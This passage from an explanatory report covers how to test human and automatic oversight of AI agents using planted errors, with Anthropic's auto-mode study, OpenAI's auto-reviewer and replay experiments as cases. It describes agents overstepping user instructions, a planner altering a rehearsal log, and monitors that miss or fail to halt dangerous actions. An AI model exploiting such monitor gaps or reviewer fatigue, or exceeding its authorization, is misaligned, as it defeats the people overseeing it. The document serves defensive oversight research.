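| Bad plan, reassuring forecast | Her miss rate when the forecast misses | About 100, to estimate it within 10 points |
| The same bad plans, no forecast | Her miss rate alone and, by comparison, how much she copies | About 80 with a forecast and 80 without, to detect a rise from 70 to 88 percent |
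| Bad plan, honest forecast | How often she overrides a correct warning | 60 with no overrides, to support a rate of 5 percent or less |
| Good plan, alarming forecast | How often a false warning stops useful work | About 100, to estimate it within 10 points |

The rise from 70 to 88 percent is the one estimated earlier for the Spanish family doctors. An engineer would recognize a plan she had already reviewed, so half the engineers should see each bad plan with its forecast and the other half should see it without.

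The team has to weight the results by how often each kind of forecast occurs in real use. Suppose engineers approve 90 percent of bad plans with reassuring forecasts and 5 percent of bad plans with accurate ones. A test with equal numbers of each would give a miss rate of 47.5 percent. If the planner's real forecasts fail to predict the harm in 20 percent of harmful plans, the miss rate of the whole procedure is 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 5, or 22 percent.

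According to the table, the test needs about 340 cases. A company that reviews 20 plans a week and plants two more among them would need over three years to collect that many. It will have to get most of its cases from practice sessions with old plans, and use the few it plants in live work to check that engineers behave the same way in both settings.

A planted plan should look as much as possible like a real one. Airport software adds a fictional threat to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. Similarly, the team can take a genuine merge and alter one step so that it drops the marketing field. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, also suggests replaying near misses. When the right answer to an old case is unclear, the report suggests having people evaluate it with enough time and resources, then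 comparing their verdict with what reviewers catch under their normal workload.

The team can collect false forecasts by giving the planner a few hundred known bad plans and keeping the ones it wrongly rates as safe. Those plans may also be hard for the engineer to judge, so they give a better estimate of her miss rate in real work than obviously bad plans would. Pairing an obviously bad plan with a reassuring forecast written by the team tests whether engineers copy forecasts on easy cases.

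Pistillo and colleagues propose planting flaws across all of an AI system's activity, so that the test also covers flaws that never reach a person. If the company sends the engineer only the 20 plans with the worst forecasts, a bad plan with an excellent forecast may be approved without her seeing it. A test that planted flaws only in the plans she reviews would not reveal this.

Pistillo and colleagues expect tests with planted errors to overstate how often people catch real ones, because people look harder when they suspect a test. Planting errors may also improve attention. *A Reference Architecture for Plausible Threat Image Projection (TIP)* (2020) cites earlier studies in which projected threats made airport screeners more vigilant. That is a good reason to keep planting errors, but the measured miss rate may apply only while the planting continues.

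Approving a planted plan must do no harm, so the deployment software should detect the plan and block it. As a second safeguard, the plan should name a database that exists only for the test. The engineers should know that the company plants errors, but not when, and someone should tell them after each decision whether the plan contained a planted error. The team should keep planted cases out of the planner's forecast record and training data.

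### Anthropic's test with 1,053 people

Anthropic ran a planted-error test before it made "auto mode" the default in its coding agent, Claude Code. In this mode, a separate model checks risky actions and blocks dangerous ones, so the user sees far fewer permission requests. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports how this check compared with people.

A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for coding work in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so the dangerous command never ran. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behavior the study measured.

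The testers stopped 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands, and the automatic check blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Anthropic also published how many commands only one side stopped, from which we can work out the rest:

| | Tester stopped it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Check allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

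The testers stopped 15 percent of the commands that the check blocked (137 of 937), but only 5 percent of those it missed (6 of 116). If the testers' errors had been independent of the check's, the testers would have stopped about 16 of the 116. Adding the testers to the check would have raised detection from 89.0 to only 89.6 percent, compared with 90.5 percent if the errors had been independent.

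Copying can't explain this result, because the testers saw ordinary prompts without the check's verdict. Some commands were probably harder than others for both the testers and the check to recognize as dangerous.

Counting shared errors alone would have made the dependence look mild. The testers and the check shared 110 misses, compared with about 100 expected under independence. That ratio of 1.10 is below the limit of 1.2 that Amoei and colleagues suggested for hospitals, but it could not have exceeded 1.16 because the check missed only 116 commands in all. When one side misses almost everything, the share of the other side's misses that it catches is a more useful measure.

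The 95 percent confidence interval for the 5 percent figure runs from about 2 to 11 percent, even if we treat the 1,053 tests as independent. Anthropic does not say how many different commands it used. If it used only a few, one or two could account for most of the check's misses.

The study also has limits as evidence about plan approval. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the result supported a change it wanted to make. The prompts showed commands without forecasts, so the study did not measure whether people resist false reassurance. It does not report how many safe commands the testers rejected. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier test in which the check blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 real actions.

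The testers were not working on their own projects either, which may matter a great deal, because they had less to lose and may not have known what the owner of a real project would want. The earlier test included 52 real actions that went beyond what an employee had asked Claude to do, and the check missed 17 percent of them. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as authorized by the user. For instance, it might treat a request to clean up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's history. A user knows what she meant, so she might catch such mistakes where a paid tester would not.

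Those 52 actions probably make both the check and the users look better than they are. They came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the set could not include dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

### Loss of attention and approval rates

The testers also stopped fewer dangerous commands as their sessions went on, from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. Anthropic does not give the number of tests behind each figure. If the dangerous commands did not appear at random points, some of the drop may also be due to differences between the testers who reached 50 prompts and those who did not. For example, those who reached 50 may have clicked more quickly.

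Fatigue is still the most likely main cause, so a company should plant errors late in the day as well as early. Reid and colleagues recommend capping each reviewer's workload and tracking how long she spends on each decision and how many planted errors she catches. When requests exceed the cap, the company should slow the agents down, pause less important work or add reviewers. But shorter sessions would not have fixed the procedure in this study, since even fresh testers approved more than four in five dangerous commands.

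Anthropic reports that in ordinary use people reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents but only 3 percent of individual permission prompts. The difference suggests that people read plans more carefully, which is encouraging for plan approval, but it doesn't show that they reject the harmful ones. A user may reject a plan because she prefers another design, and it is easy to ask for changes before work begins. Someone who rejected 39 percent of plans at random would stop about 39 percent of the harmful ones, almost three times the rate at which testers stopped dangerous commands.

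A low rejection rate can also be correct. If 1 request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9 percent. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes an automatic reviewer at OpenAI that approved 99.1 percent of real requests to act outside a restricted environment and denied 90.3 percent of artificial cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions. OpenAI used artificial cases because its real traffic contained too few dangerous ones, which is also the reason to plant errors when testing plan approval.

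Changes in approval rates are just as ambiguous. Users accepted 93 percent of prompts according to Anthropic's earlier article, and 97 percent according to the August one. Users may have become less careful, Claude may have proposed fewer bad actions, or the two samples may have differed.

Approval rates also leave out commands that nobody is asked to approve. A quarter of Claude Code's interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off. If users stopped 13.6 percent of dangerous commands in the other sessions, and such commands were equally common in both groups, users would stop about 10 percent overall.

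A team can measure how much a planner influences reviewers by changing which option the planner favors. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which, 86 percent of the time, people chose the option their AI agent had secretly been assigned to favor. Some would have chosen that option anyway. To account for this, the team can have the planner favor version A of a merge for half the engineers and version B for the other half. If 80 percent of the first group and 30 percent of the second choose A, the planner's preference shifted the share choosing A by 50 percentage points.

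### Replaying recorded runs

Planted errors show whether a reviewer objects, but an objection helps only if it leads to a better result. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, measured this by replaying recorded runs of AI agents that handled refunds, recalls and damaged stock for a simulated shop. The researchers restored the shop to its exact state before a chosen step, replaced one action, and let the same agent carry on. They did this five times with the new action and five times with the original one:

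*effect of the intervention = success rate with the new action − success rate with the original action*

The second term matters because an agent may do better on another attempt even without a correction. When Canale and Soulis restarted 62 failed runs at random steps without changing anything, the agents succeeded 27.7 percent of the time. A team that tried a reviewer's correction on its failed runs and saw 28 percent of them succeed might wrongly credit the correction.

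In one run, the agent failed because it sent an incomplete email to a customer who was owed compensation. Nine of the 13 AI models that diagnosed the run corrected the email, and nearly all of their replays succeeded, compared with one in five when the agent repeated its original action. An objection at nearly the right step can still make things worse. Another model changed the amount of a refund one step earlier, and all five replays failed, although the agent had succeeded three times out of five from that step without help.

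The researchers also tested five AI supervisors that watched runs without knowing how they would end. A supervisor could replace one action just before it became irreversible. The supervisors intervened in almost all the failing runs and raised the success rate by 31 to 46 percentage points. They also intervened in 1 to 8 of 25 runs that were going to succeed, but the agents usually finished the task despite these false alarms.

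A supervisor that could explain a failure afterwards could not always prevent it. GPT-6.1 Sol's corrections raised success by 45.2 points when it saw the whole failed run, but by only 30.6 points when it supervised the same runs live. It often stepped in early to make the agent read something, after which the agent could repeat its mistake. For the other three models tested in both roles, there was no clear difference between the two. All the supervisors were AI models, so the results don't show how people would do, but an engineer's ability to explain a past failed merge doesn't prove that she would have stopped it.

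A team can use the same method with a copy of its database. It restores the state before a failed merge, runs the original plan several times, then runs the engineer's corrected version the same number of times. It should also test some merges that went well, to see whether her changes would have damaged them. If customers or outside services affected the result, the copy can't reproduce the whole failure.

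### Scoring the real decisions

The team should also check how real decisions turned out. After a fixed period, such as 30 days, someone who has not seen the forecast can score each approved plan for the harm it did and for whether the engineer had knowingly accepted that harm. A merge that takes the shop offline for an hour is not a miss if the engineer agreed to the outage beforehand.

Anthropic did something similar with real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded each one for how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 percent of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode.

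Unlike the test with paid testers, this comparison uses real work, but its percentages are shares of flagged sessions only. If the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, the figure for auto mode would fall without any reduction in harm. Users also chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

To measure the harm from false alarms, the team should also run a random sample of rejected plans in a sandbox, an isolated copy where mistakes can't affect the real system, and run each plan's eventual replacement from the same starting point. Suppose 30 of 40 rejected merges cause no problems in the sandbox. If their replacements work equally well and took ten minutes to write, those 30 false alarms did little harm. If half the replacements save fewer hours or lose records, the rejections did real damage.

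Trębacz and colleagues report that the agent at OpenAI found an acceptable way to continue after more than half of the denials it received.

### When to change or end the procedure

The company should decide before the test how it will respond to each result, who will act and by when. The TSA's experience shows why. GAO had to recommend that individual airports submit complete results from their projected-weapon tests. GAO's *Aviation Security* later found that a new process for fixing weaknesses exposed by covert tests had not fully worked, and recommended setting deadlines.

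Suppose the company plants bad plans with reassuring forecasts in batches of 30 and will accept a miss rate of at most 10 percent. If the engineers miss none, the procedure passes, because a true miss rate of 10 percent would produce that result only 4 percent of the time. If they miss seven or more, it fails, because a true rate of 10 percent would produce that result less than 3 percent of the time. If they miss one to six, the company plants another batch. Repeated batches make it more likely that the procedure passes by luck, so the company should set a maximum number in advance.

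Adding a reviewer makes sense if she catches enough of what the present procedure misses. In the 1,000-plan example with dependent errors, the company approves 873 plans, 18 of them harmful. Suppose a second review costs $50 and a harmful plan costs $20,000. Reviewing all 873 again would cost $43,650, so the second reviewer has to catch at least 12 percent of the 18 harmful plans to cover that cost, and more if she also raises false alarms. An engineer who reads the same documents may catch 5 percent of the harmful plans, the same share the testers caught of the commands the check missed, while one who tests the backup may catch half.

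If engineers catch bad plans early in the day but miss them later in the day, a second engineer can help by sharing the workload, even if she has no special skill.

A forecaster needs replacing when its miss rate is above the break-even point, which the team can estimate from the planted cases. If engineers miss 30 of 100 bad plans without a forecast and 90 of 100 with a reassuring one, the estimated break-even point is one third, but sampling error alone means it could be anywhere from about 25 to 45 percent. A forecaster that misses 60 percent of harmful plans is clearly doing damage, while one that misses 35 percent needs more testing. The company can hide the forecasts from engineers immediately while it looks for a better forecaster.

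A replacement should work from different evidence where possible. Anthropic's check reads the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so that the explanations can't sway it toward approval. Including the explanations and the output of the agent's tools made the check worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request.

The company should limit the planner to reversible steps when its miss rate is too high to risk permanent damage but low enough to risk damage the company can undo. The planner could still copy and compare the customer tables, but it could not delete the old ones. The same limit suits a new planner whose record is too short to show that its failure rate is low.

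A recent incident is another reason to restrict the planner for a while. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) found that models that used an agent's history of errors predicted its later errors better than models that ignored it, on two sets of recorded runs. The analysis was exploratory, and the researchers tested their rule for handing control back and forth only in simulation. The paper therefore supports watching the planner more closely after an incident but doesn't show for how long.

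Some failures should stop approvals at once, whatever the average rates, such as a planner altering a rehearsal log, a planted plan running on the live database, or a rejection failing to halt the work. The company should keep timing each test until the work has stopped, because stopping can take much longer than noticing the problem. In an incident that OpenAI disclosed, described by Pistillo and colleagues, a monitor flagged an agent's behavior within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours.

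Software can apply simple stopping rules itself. Auto mode goes back to asking the user after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session.

Before restarting, the team should test the repaired procedure on planted errors that nobody used to design the repair. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, did this after attacking Anthropic's check and suggesting improvements. The strengthened check caught about half of the new attacks that the original missed, but it missed about 2 percent of those the original caught.

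A company may also stop requiring human approval for routine steps because that approval adds almost nothing, as Anthropic did by default for many users. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. Nothing in its study suggests that another permission prompt would provide that review. To review the deletion of the old customer tables, the engineer needs time, the comparison with the backup and the power to stop the deletion. The company should test that review with planted errors too.
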